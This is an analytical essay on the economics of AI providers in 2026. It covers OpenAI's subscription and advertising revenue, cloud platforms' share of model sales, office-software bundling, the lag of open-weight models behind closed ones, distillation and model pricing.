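Third-quarter revenue allows a rough check on which of these is closest. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion and that Friar said consumers supplied about half. Advertising was probably about $0.25 billion of that half, which leaves $4.75 billion from subscriptions, or $19 billion a year. ChatGPT gained about 22 million paying users during the quarter and ended it with nearly 100 million, so it averaged about 89 million, each paying roughly $18 a month. The true consumer average is somewhat higher, because the 89 million includes business seats. A few people on $200 plans pull the average up, so many others must pay less than $20.

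The number of payers rose by about 28% over the quarter, while consumer revenue rose by 20%. Cheaper plans would produce a gap like that, and so would timing, since someone who subscribed in September paid for only a few weeks of the quarter.

### Selling advertisements to the rest

About 1.1 billion people use ChatGPT each week without paying. OpenAI began showing advertisements there in about February 2026. On 31 August, it announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that its advertising business had reached a run rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days. Sarah Friar put the run rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales of 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

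The pre-holiday run rate of $2 billion, about $5.5 million a day, is a better number to use than the later $3 billion, about $8.2 million a day, because Cyber Monday is one of the busiest days of the year for online shops. January's revenue will show how much of the increase was seasonal.

OpenAI tells advertisers that people share a lot of detail with ChatGPT. Someone planning a new kitchen may give it the budget, room size and deadline, but would type only a few words into a search engine. OpenAI's system chooses an advertisement based on the conversation and, in some countries and with some settings, also on the user's earlier activity. It labels the advertisement and keeps it separate from the answer. OpenAI says advertisers cannot influence answers or read private conversations. In most campaigns, advertisers pay for clicks or bid for an outcome such as a purchase. Since May, small firms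 have been able to buy space themselves through an online tool.

There is less evidence on whether the advertisements work. OpenAI cites one online shop whose sales from advertising were three times its advertising spend over 28 days. If the shop keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, the $3 in sales from each $1 of advertising leaves 90 cents, and some of those customers might have bought anyway. OpenAI also chose the example. The growth in spending is better evidence, because tens of thousands of advertisers are using their own money, although many may still be experimenting.

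About 0.9 billion of August's billion users paid nothing, so each dollar of yearly advertising revenue per non-paying user added up to about $0.9 billion. With 1.2 billion users, it adds up to about $1.1 billion. An advertising run rate of $2 billion is therefore about $1.80 a year per non-paying user, less than a tenth of what a $20 subscriber pays in a month. It is also only about 4% of OpenAI's total run rate of roughly $50 billion.

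Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of advertisements costs it very little at these rates. If Claude had 100 million free users and could earn $1.80 a year from each, Anthropic would be giving up $180 million a year, against a run rate of about $80 billion. The promise may pay for itself if it reassures people who give Claude confidential documents. The same promise would cost OpenAI much more, because it has eleven times as many non-paying users as in this example, and the cost would rise every year if advertising keeps growing.

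### From private use to use at work

In June 2025, Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, described a "really tight interconnect" between consumer growth and business adoption, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Added 1 Million Paying Businesses Subscribers Since February*. That November, OpenAI said companies needed shorter trials and had less trouble introducing ChatGPT to staff because so many people already knew it.

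Consumer use can plausibly lead to business sales. Employees who use ChatGPT at home need little training. Some will already be pasting company documents into personal accounts, which gives their employer a reason to buy a business plan it can control.

OpenAI's business use grew alongside ChatGPT's audience, which is consistent with consumer reach bringing in business customers. Paying business users rose from 2 million in February 2025 to 3 million in June and 9 million in February 2026. OpenAI counted 1 million business customers in November 2025, 2 million in July 2026 and 2.5 million in September. But better models would have raised both private and business use even if neither affected the other. A proper test would compare companies whose staff already used ChatGPT with similar companies whose staff did not.

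Anthropic's success weakens this part of the argument. Nearly every developer who chose Claude Code in 2025 must have done so despite knowing ChatGPT. Familiarity probably matters more for some purchases than for others. An office manager buying 50 chat seats may well pick the best-known name, but an engineer choosing an API model can run the same tasks on three models and compare the results. With usage billing, the engineer's choice can also bring the provider far more revenue.

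Friar's own account of the third quarter supports the same conclusion. She credited the growth in business revenue to products for coding and cybersecurity, with the assistant Dots starting to enter companies, and few people have probably learned to use a cybersecurity product at home. On the other hand, she said that OpenAI's products for small and medium-sized firms grew more in that quarter than in the previous six combined. Familiarity should matter most in a firm of five people, where the owner's personal habits strongly influence what software the company buys. The spread of Codex after OpenAI put it in the ChatGPT desktop app also supports her view, at least for user numbers.

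### OpenAI's turn towards business

OpenAI began 2026 with about 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). Friar had expected the two to be equal at the end of the year. In mid-August she told shareholders that business revenue had already passed consumer revenue. In November she described the split as even.

Those last two statements don't sit well together. If business revenue was ahead in the summer and then grew faster, it should have been clearly ahead for the quarter. The November figures at least agree with one another. Let *b* and *c* be business and consumer revenue in the second quarter, in billions of dollars. Total revenue was $6.7 billion, then $10 billion, while business revenue doubled and consumer revenue rose by 20%:

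*b* + *c* = 6.7

2*b* + 1.2*c* = 10

The solution is *b* = 2.45 and *c* = 4.25.

| Estimated revenue | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers, including advertising | $4.25 billion | $5.1 billion | $0.85 billion |
| Businesses | $2.45 billion | $4.9 billion | $2.45 billion |

That gives the even split Friar described. The estimates are rough because OpenAI has also used "doubled" for the business run rate, which may differ from the quarter's revenue, and the August claim may have rested on a run rate too. On these figures, businesses supplied about three-quarters of the quarter's growth. Consumer revenue of $5 billion a quarter is still very large. Anthropic took nine months to earn $6.9 billion from all its subscriptions, including those it sells to companies.

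On 3 December, Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff in a memo that the company's main measure was now "time-discounted revenue" rather than the number of people using ChatGPT, according to Neely (2026), in *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*. Discounting means that a dollar expected in three years counts for less than a dollar today. Brockman said the free and cheap plans would stay, but that OpenAI would sometimes build first for those who can pay. The company had already moved resources to Codex and dropped some other projects, including a video app. The memo came after two months in which OpenAI's total run rate had hardly moved.

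OpenAI launched its Dots agent in September for paying users only, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, told reporters to expect a version for billions of people "someday", according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

OpenAI's business revenue may be partly a result of its popularity with consumers, as defenders of consumer reach can argue, but the revenue figures are not enough to establish this. If OpenAI believed its audience was its main asset, though, it probably would not have stopped using audience size as its main measure.

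### Free rivals, and the example of search and social media

A ChatGPT user can try Gemini for free in a browser tab, with almost none of the switching costs that a large company faces. They may lose their past conversations and whatever ChatGPT has remembered about them, which will matter to some people.

OpenAI's rivals also have consumer reach. Google can put Gemini in front of people who use its search engine and Android phones. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is promoting a free agent called Muse and plans to pay for it by taking a cut of transactions. If the number of people who already use a company's apps decides which provider succeeds, Google and Meta are at least as well placed as OpenAI.

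The usual reply is that search and social media also looked unprofitable for years. Google began selling advertisements through AdWords in 2000, and its revenue grew from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Facebook passed a billion monthly users in 2012, six years after opening to the general public, and earned about $4.3 billion from advertising that year, or roughly $4 per user. In 2024 Meta earned $161 billion from advertising, about $48 for each of its 3.35 billion daily users. On this reading, ChatGPT's $1.80 per user after less than a year is a good start.

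The illustrative cases below show what that growth would be worth. Those with an average price of $14 assume that half of subscribers pay $8 and half pay $20.

| Case | Subscriptions | Advertising | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million payers at $14, $1.80 per non-payer | $16.8 billion | $2.0 billion | $18.8 billion |
| The same users, all payers at $20 | $24.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $26.0 billion |
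| The same users, payers at $14, $48 per non-payer | $16.8 billion | $52.8 billion | $69.6 billion |
| OpenAI's 2030 projection of 220 million payers and 2.6 billion users, at $14 and $10 | $37.0 billion | $23.8 billion | $60.8 billion |

Moving every subscriber to the $20 plan would add about $7 billion. Earning as much per non-paying user as Meta earns per daily user would add about $51 billion, more than OpenAI's current run rate. The case for much higher consumer revenue therefore depends mostly on future advertising, even though subscriptions bring in nearly all consumer revenue now.

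Meta's $48 is an optimistic target for ChatGPT. Meta earns it from people who open its apps every day and scroll past many advertisements, while some of ChatGPT's weekly users ask one question and leave. A chatbot answer also costs more to produce than a page of friends' photographs. And Facebook's users had friends there, which gave them a reason to stay that ChatGPT's users lack.

Google is the closer precedent, since anyone could switch to another search engine and most people never did. That supports the argument about habit, but Google also paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' browsers and phones, according to evidence in the US government's antitrust case against it. OpenAI would have to buy such placements too, or persuade people to keep choosing ChatGPT on devices where Google has already installed Gemini.

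## The case that owners of clouds and workplace software will win

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have a hold over business computing similar to Google's hold over phones and browsers. Most large companies already rent computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft's Azure or Google Cloud, and most office workers spend their day in Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace. People who expect these three companies to win argue that new models reach most businesses through products the three already sell, and run in data centres they already own. On this view, it matters little to Amazon whether Claude or GPT is ahead in a given month, because it sells both.

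Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors in July 2026 that models are "an input" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*). He wants companies to keep their data and working methods in Microsoft's products and switch models freely. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects six to eight models to be capable of at least 95% of the work within two to three years, and most customers to use several of them (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). If Jassy is right, the valuable business is the platform where customers choose and run models.

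Good figures show that cloud providers make money whichever model leads, but there is much less evidence that their own models and assistants will replace Claude or ChatGPT at work.

### Buying a model through a cloud

Amazon's Bedrock service lets a company call models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others through its AWS account. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry work in much the same way.

Suppose an insurer has promised to spend $10 million with AWS this year in return for a discount, and is on course to use only $9 million but will owe the full amount anyway. If Bedrock spending counts towards the total under its contract, the insurer can buy $1 million of Claude there at no extra cost, while the same tokens from Anthropic would cost another $1 million. Free credits, which cloud providers often give to start-ups, have the same effect. The insurer's security team has also approved AWS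 already, and AWS stores the claims that the insurer wants Claude to read. If it bought directly from Anthropic, it would have to vet a new supplier and send customers' records outside its existing systems.

The marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue grew to 48% in the first half of 2026, which fits this account. Transactions on Google's marketplace grew more than sevenfold in a year, according to *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), a transcript of remarks by Google's chief executive. But Pichai also reported that existing customers were exceeding their spending commitments by more than 50%, and a customer who has exceeded a commitment has none left to use up. At Google, at least, convenience and security approval probably explain more of the growth than customers using up spending they had already committed to.

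Cloud providers also sell more than tokens when customers adopt agents. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, gave investors the example of an agent that needs computing to carry out a task, storage for its memory and a database for looking things up. Google can sell all of these even to a customer whose agent runs on Claude.

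### Where a dollar spent on Claude goes

When a business spends a dollar on Claude through AWS, Amazon keeps roughly 16 cents as a fee, based on the 2025 average for Amazon and Google. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $17.0 billion, according to Sacra, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue. If Anthropic bought all of that compute and infrastructure from Amazon, Amazon would receive 74 cents of the customer's dollar, and Anthropic would have 26 cents left for staff, marketing and everything else.

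In practice, Anthropic buys computing from all three clouds and other suppliers, and the 58 cents includes the cost of training new models. So the cloud that makes the sale gets less than 74 cents, and the other two also earn some money from it.

On this reckoning, the 20 cents in the dollar that OpenAI used to receive on Azure sales looks less harsh than it first appears, because Microsoft also ran the models on its own computers. Anthropic's 84 cents shrinks to 26 once it has paid for computing. (OpenAI still had to train its models out of the 20 cents, so the comparison flatters Microsoft a little.)

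The clouds earn far more from supplying Anthropic with computing than from selling Claude. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so the clouds' marketplaces sold about $7.8 billion of Claude, and a 16% fee on those sales comes to roughly $1.25 billion. Anthropic's computing bill in the same period was about $8.9 billion. Even if only half of that went to the three clouds, they would have received more than three times as much for computing as for selling Claude. If a customer leaves Bedrock to buy directly from Anthropic, Amazon loses the fee but may still supply the computing.

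Fried points out that the same three companies are also Anthropic's investors and competitors. According to InterCapital, Amazon had already invested $8 billion when it promised up to $25 billion more in April 2026, and Anthropic agreed in return to spend over $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Before Anthropic went public, Google reportedly owned about 14% of it, according to the investment site Parameter. At Sacra's valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 14% stake would be worth $210 billion, or nearly five years of Google Cloud's operating profit at its latest rate. The real value will differ because Anthropic has since issued new shares and its share price has risen.

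Google therefore gains whether a business chooses Gemini or Claude. But the two compete for Google's chips. Pichai said in July that Google could not supply all the computing its customers wanted, and a chip rented to Anthropic cannot also run Gemini.

### What the clouds earn

The latest quarterly results show how large these businesses are. The AWS figures come from Amazon (2026), the Azure figures from Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (2026), and the Google Cloud figures from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

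| Business, July to September 2026 | Revenue | Growth in a year | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% | $17.8 billion |
| Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | Not given |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | $11.1 billion |

So far, supplying the computing has been more profitable than supplying the model. AWS kept 39 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit and Google Cloud kept 36. Anthropic made an operating loss of 3 cents per dollar, or a profit of 15 cents before share-based pay and charitable donations.

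Operating profit overstates how much cash the clouds generate, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years it will be in use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on buildings and equipment in the quarter, and its free cash flow (the cash left after such spending) was minus $9.1 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over twelve months. If demand for AI falls short, the clouds will own many half-empty data centres.

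These totals also cover much more than AI models, including ordinary storage, databases and, at Google, AI hardware that customers install in their own data centres. Kurian called those hardware sales a meaningful contributor to growth.

Model providers are among the clouds' biggest customers. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter, according to *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) by the German technology site dasTECHNO. That equals 30% of Azure's revenue and is about as much as OpenAI received from all its own customers that quarter. If the $10 billion figure is right, Microsoft depends heavily on one customer, although on the earnings call Nadella contrasted its broad customer base with clouds that rely on "like four customers who buy a lot of capacity" (Millward, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, 2026).

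### Cheaper computing on their own chips

Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, TPUs and Trainium, so they don't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. Amazon told investors that its chips saved customers more than $2 billion in the third quarter (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). That figure includes savings from Graviton, a general-purpose processor, as well as from Trainium.

Cloud providers also benefit from controlling their own data centres. Jassy said that a cloud's operating margin is about 35 percentage points lower on capacity it rents from neoclouds (smaller firms that specialise in AI computing) than in data centres it leases for the long term. A drop that large would cut AWS's operating profit from 39 cents on each dollar of revenue to 4 cents.

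A provider with costs this low could undercut OpenAI and Anthropic and still make money. But Google and Amazon share part of the advantage with their rivals, since Anthropic runs Claude on both companies' chips. Google now sells TPU systems for use outside its own cloud, and Amazon plans to do the same with Trainium by the end of 2027. Google's remaining advantage is the difference between what a chip costs it and what it charges Anthropic to use that chip. Google could use that difference to lower Gemini prices, but it would give up money it can earn today by renting the chip out.

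### Bundling AI with office software

Microsoft builds its assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. It has also begun selling a licence, E7, that combines Copilot with security software and a tool for managing agents.

When a firm already has an assistant through a bundle, it is harder to persuade its finance department to pay for another. For a firm with 10,000 office workers, Claude Enterprise seats would cost at least $2.4 million a year before token charges. If the firm has already bought E7, its staff have Copilot, so Claude has to be worth at least $2.4 million a year more than Copilot to justify the expense.

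Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in October that E7 had "millions of paid seats". Microsoft did not give a new total for Copilot, according to Millward. Nadella instead reported that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, and that the number of customers with over 50,000 Copilot seats had risen more than eightfold.

Revenue has grown much less than the number of daily users. Microsoft 365's business cloud revenue grew 17%, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. Either Copilot is still small compared with the Office subscriptions it comes with, or many of the new daily users work for companies that had paid for their seats before anyone used them, or both. In each case, the growth in users overstates the growth in sales.

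Microsoft also chooses the model for most Copilot queries. In October, 90% of them used an automatic mode that sends each task to one of several models according to quality, speed and cost. The office worker may never learn which model was used. The 40-step coding task described earlier costs $1.94 on Opus 5.5 with full caching. The same tokens cost $1.16 on Sonnet 5.5, which charges half as much for new input and output but the same 20 cents per million for cached text. When the customer pays a fixed fee, whoever controls the routing can keep the 78-cent difference by choosing Sonnet. A model provider that sells through Copilot has to compete for every task and has no direct relationship with the person who set it.

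Anthropic offers Claude inside Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace through its own integrations, so that customers can keep their office software and still choose Claude. This approach is vulnerable because Microsoft and Google control the software that Claude has to connect to.

### Google's new models and Amazon's open one

For much of 2026 Google had the customers and the chips but not the model that developers preferred. In July its Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in testing, and Pichai told investors that Google had begun training the next generation, Gemini 4. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon was at the top of one AI index by late October. Google released another model, Neon, in late November. Forlini reports that it has been gaining share on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

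This is good news for Google, but it is little evidence of how much distribution helps. A developer on OpenRouter can pick any model from a list, and Google's sales staff, office software and cloud contracts don't affect that choice. Neon is gaining there because people like the model or its price.

Google's business customers are a better test. Gemini Enterprise, Google's main product for businesses, is a platform for building agents and connecting them to a company's systems. Nearly 90% of the Fortune 100 used it in October, the same share Pichai gave in July, but a company would count as a user even if only one department were trying it. Spending is more informative. According to Kurian, customers who used Gemini Enterprise in the third quarter of 2025 had more than quadrupled their spending a year later. Anthropic's existing customers increased theirs about ninefold.

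Google publishes no revenue figure for Gemini alone, but its traffic allows a rough estimate. Customers' software sent and received about 16 billion tokens a minute through Google's model APIs early in the year, 22 billion in July and nearly 32 billion in October. At the October rate, Google would process about 4,200 trillion tokens in a quarter. If Google earned 20 cents per million tokens, Anthropic's price for stored text, it would make $0.85 billion. At $2 per million, Anthropic's price for new input to Sonnet, it would make $8.5 billion, half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Google's actual revenue is probably towards the lower end, because agents mostly reread stored text and Pichai describes Google's cheap Flash models as its workhorses.

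In the first week of December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run. Amazon can't charge others for the model, but many of the companies that adopt it will rent the computers from AWS. If a customer replaces Claude with Ergo on AWS, Amazon also no longer has to pass 84 cents of each dollar to Anthropic. Forlini reports a good reception, but after only a few days we can infer little about whether businesses will use it.

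Bedrock's token volume rose nearly 17-fold in a year, and spending by Fortune 500 companies rose nearly sevenfold. Jassy thinks Bedrock could become as large as EC2, the computer-rental service at the core of AWS. But much of this growth may be demand for other companies' models, since Bedrock offers models including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

### Why they did not lead in coding agents

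The growth of Claude Code suggests that distribution alone does not decide which company leads in coding agents. Microsoft owns GitHub, where a large part of the world's developers store and review their code, and makes one of the most popular code editors. It also introduced GitHub Copilot in 2021, more than three years before Claude Code. Anthropic had no code host, editor or cloud of its own, but Claude Code still reached a run rate of $1 billion in nine months.

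Google did no better. Its coding tool, Antigravity, had 2.4 million weekly users in July 2026, about half as many as OpenAI had reported for Codex in early June. Google's cloud offered Claude alongside Gemini, and many customers bought Claude even though Google's salespeople could steer them to Gemini.

People who expect cloud owners to win can reply that Microsoft had distribution for a different product, because the early GitHub Copilot mostly suggested the next few lines of code. That's true, but Microsoft's distribution didn't stop developers from seeking out a better product when one appeared.

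Coding agents may be unusually hard to sell as part of a bundle, though. Developers often choose their own tools, while in most other departments the IT staff choose the software and an agent's work is harder to check. Distribution ought to matter more in those departments, so the cloud companies could lose in coding and still do well in the rest of the office.

Agent use on GitHub is growing too. Microsoft bills part of it through usage credits, and Nadella said in October that use of those credits had more than doubled. Without a starting amount, this growth can't be compared with Claude Code's revenue.

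### Whether a bundle could still win late

Bundled products have overtaken early leaders before. Slack, a chat service for companies, launched in 2014. Microsoft released its rival, Teams, in 2017 and included it in Office subscriptions at no extra charge. In July 2019 Microsoft reported that Teams had 13 million daily users, more than Slack's last published figure of 10 million. Teams had taken a little over two years to pass Slack, which by then was more than five years old. Claude Code is not yet two years old, so on that timetable its early lead would be very weak evidence that it will stay ahead.

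Other bundles failed. Microsoft made Bing the default search engine in its Windows browser, but most people kept using Google. The difference is probably that Teams was good enough for most offices, while people noticed when search results were worse. Copilot could succeed like Teams or fail like Bing, depending on how easily an accountant or a lawyer can see that another agent is better.

An agent is harder to give away than a chat service because each task costs Microsoft money, while carrying another chat message costs it almost nothing. A developer who gives an agent ten tasks like the $1.94 one on each of 20 working days uses $388 of tokens a month at list price. Even if Microsoft's own cost were a quarter of that, it would come to $97 a month for each such developer, too much to include in the price of an ordinary office licence. Microsoft has therefore started to charge for heavier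 use. On 1 December 2026, it turned on usage billing by default for Copilot licences sold to smaller firms, with a limit of 4,000 credits per user per month that customers can adjust or set to zero. Hood expects office customers to adopt usage billing more slowly than coders did.

Google is better placed than Microsoft to offer a cheap bundle because it owns the model, the chips and the office software. Microsoft no longer owes OpenAI a revenue share, but it still has to buy any Claude tokens it uses.

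Anthropic can also build or buy distribution. Forrester suggested in June that Anthropic could use money from the share sale to buy software companies, embed Claude in their products and block other models. Anthropic already has some large partners outside the three clouds. The consulting firm Deloitte, for example, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, according to Sacra.

A marketplace fee well above 16 cents in the dollar would show the clouds pulling ahead, because it would mean they were using their position to take more of each sale. A further rise in Anthropic's 48% would be weaker evidence, since Claude's popularity alone could cause it. Other signs would be a larger share of Bedrock spending going to Amazon's own models, and of Copilot queries going to Microsoft's. Microsoft 365's business revenue should also grow clearly faster than 17% if companies are paying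 for Copilot in large numbers.

Gemini Enterprise could provide the strongest evidence, but only after Google's models fall behind again. If its customers keep increasing their spending while Anthropic or OpenAI has the better model, Google's contracts and office software are probably why they stay. In the autumn of 2026 Google had both strong new models and strong distribution, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

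## The case that models are interchangeable and no lead lasts

Jassy's forecast that six to eight models will soon do nearly all the work suits Amazon, which can sell any of them. It is bad news for a company whose main business is training models. The argument against such companies runs as follows:

1. Rivals match the best model's quality within months.
2. Customers can move their work to another model at little cost.
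3. Providers therefore have to lower prices towards what a model costs to run. The money saved stays with customers, or with firms that build products on the models.

The argument depends most on the claim about quality. Easy switching hurts a provider only when a rival's model is good enough to switch to. Until then it helps the leader, because its rivals' customers can leave just as easily. If each of Anthropic's leads lasted three months and it released a better model every three months, no single lead would last, but Anthropic would always be ahead and could always charge extra. Prices will fall towards cost only if rival models are good enough at the same time, and for the work that customers pay most for.

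Some buyers already worry about competition between model providers. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. Michael Levine, finance chief at Fireblocks, told Axios that nobody can make a three- or five-year bet, because any company might jump ahead of the rest. Levine's worry differs from Rogers's because a company that jumps ahead can also charge a premium.

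PitchBook accepts that leads in model quality are short, and puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months. It argues that switching costs do not decline in the same way, because companies have built Claude Code into their testing and compliance systems.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Open-weight models put the most pressure on prices, because a hosting company can run one and sell access without having paid to train it. The best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese company Moonshot AI began selling it on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November.

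Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored as high and the release of the open model's weights. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
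| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released at the start of September. By 3 December, Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Anthropic had meanwhile released Fable 5.2, which scored 368 to Kimi's 337.

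Kimi's position changed more sharply in the firm's other ranking, the Intelligence Index. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Kimi scored 55 at launch, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Six weeks later, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in this index, but new closed models are the more likely cause of the wider gap.

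The length of the lag also depends heavily on the test. Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. But the research firm SemiAnalysis judged that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, seven months after GPT-4o's release. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis written after January 2025, compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so the eight-to-ten-month gap is probably closer to what a customer would notice.

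Kimi K3.1 Pro shows a similar gap between test results and actual use. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Agent Arena ranks models on people's own sessions with agents, using signs such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that across more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi ranked first among open-weight models but 13th overall.

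Rivals match the leader's model within months, but by then the leader has released a newer one. A rival's model is enough for a company whose work the best model could already do in the summer, though a company with harder problems still has a reason to pay for the newest one.

### Distillation

A developer can catch up faster through distillation. It might collect a million programming tasks, send them to Claude, keep the solutions that pass the tasks' tests, and train its own model to produce similar ones. The developer then avoids much of the trial and error that went into building Claude.

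It is also cheap. The 40-step bug fix described earlier costs $1.94 on Opus 5.5 with full caching, so a million such fixes would cost $1.94 million, compared with the roughly $9.9 billion Anthropic spends on computing each quarter.

Anthropic attributed 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers who broke its rules. Because this figure also covers breaches other than distillation, it is an upper limit on the share of revenue that came from distillation Anthropic detected. The outside experts in Fried's report think distillation accounts for much of it, but there is no public breakdown.

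The total of roughly $2 billion would pay for about a billion of those bug fixes. A developer would learn very little from the billionth, so a good part of the money probably comes from other breaches, such as reselling access against the rules. But even if only 1% of the money went on distillation, it would buy ten million worked examples. Anthropic could therefore cut off most of the revenue from these breaches and still leave rivals with enough to learn from.

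Distillation can't easily put a rival ahead, since the copying starts only after the better model is on sale. Closed providers may also be finding methods that are harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A rival that buys Claude's answers sees the code but not whether other customers kept it.

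### What the models cost

Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than Kimi K3. Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) points out that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol have the same list price. Kimi costs half as much as Opus 5.5 and a quarter as much as Fable 5.2.

When Moonshot published the weights, Fable 5.1 still cost $10 and $50. Customers could therefore buy a model with about the same Progress Index score for a fifth of the price, two months after Anthropic first offered that score. This is the best single piece of evidence that models are interchangeable.

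It is harder to tell whether prices are near cost. In July, Rolfes (2026) estimated in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* that running a frontier model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens. If the figure is $7 for every model, the margin over running costs is 30% of the output price for Kimi, 65% for Opus 5.5 and about 83% for Fable 5.2. This calculation is crude because it applies one figure to models of different sizes, and it leaves out training costs. Still, margins are plausibly thin on older levels of quality and thick on the newest.

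Rolfes thinks that at the bottom of the market, Meta sells its Muse Spark model below cost, at $4.25 per million output tokens, because it can earn its money from advertising. Prices have also fallen at the top, where by October Anthropic's newest Opus cost 20% less than the one on sale in July. Rolfes had given a 70% chance that Anthropic would hold its prices through August.

Very few customers will run Kimi themselves, because its 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training) take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. Most will rent it from Moonshot or another host. According to Sacra, the American company Fireworks already offers Kimi K3 on US-only servers and keeps none of the customer's data. This addresses some of the worry about sending company documents to China.

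### Cursor's own models

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is the best-known example of a customer replacing some of the models it bought. Its maker, the start-up Anysphere, let developers choose among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Anthropic supplied Cursor with models and also competed with it through Claude Code.

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company made its own model. The team compared several base models on programming knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code and kept track of a program's state. It picked Kimi K2.5, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, and trained it further on data that was mostly code. Then it had the model attempt many tasks in a copy of Cursor's working environment, rewarding good solutions and penalising wasted steps.

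Composer 2.5, the next version, started from the same Kimi model. It cost $0.50 for input and $2.50 for output, an eighth of today's Opus 5.5 prices. It scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives scores of 61.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 59.2% for GPT-5.5 at their default settings, though a rival scored 64.3% at its highest setting. According to The Decoder, Composer cost less than a dollar per task, while competing models cost up to $11.

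The tasks came from sessions by Cursor's own engineers, so the test favors a model that Cursor trained for its own product. Even if the true result was somewhat worse, the price difference is very large. With many users and an open-weight model, Cursor had found a way to keep money it would otherwise have paid to Anthropic or OpenAI.

But Cursor did more than swap one model for another. Cursor says 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5 went into its own additional training. Few of Anthropic's customers could do the same. An insurer, for example, has neither the researchers nor a product that records how thousands of programmers work.

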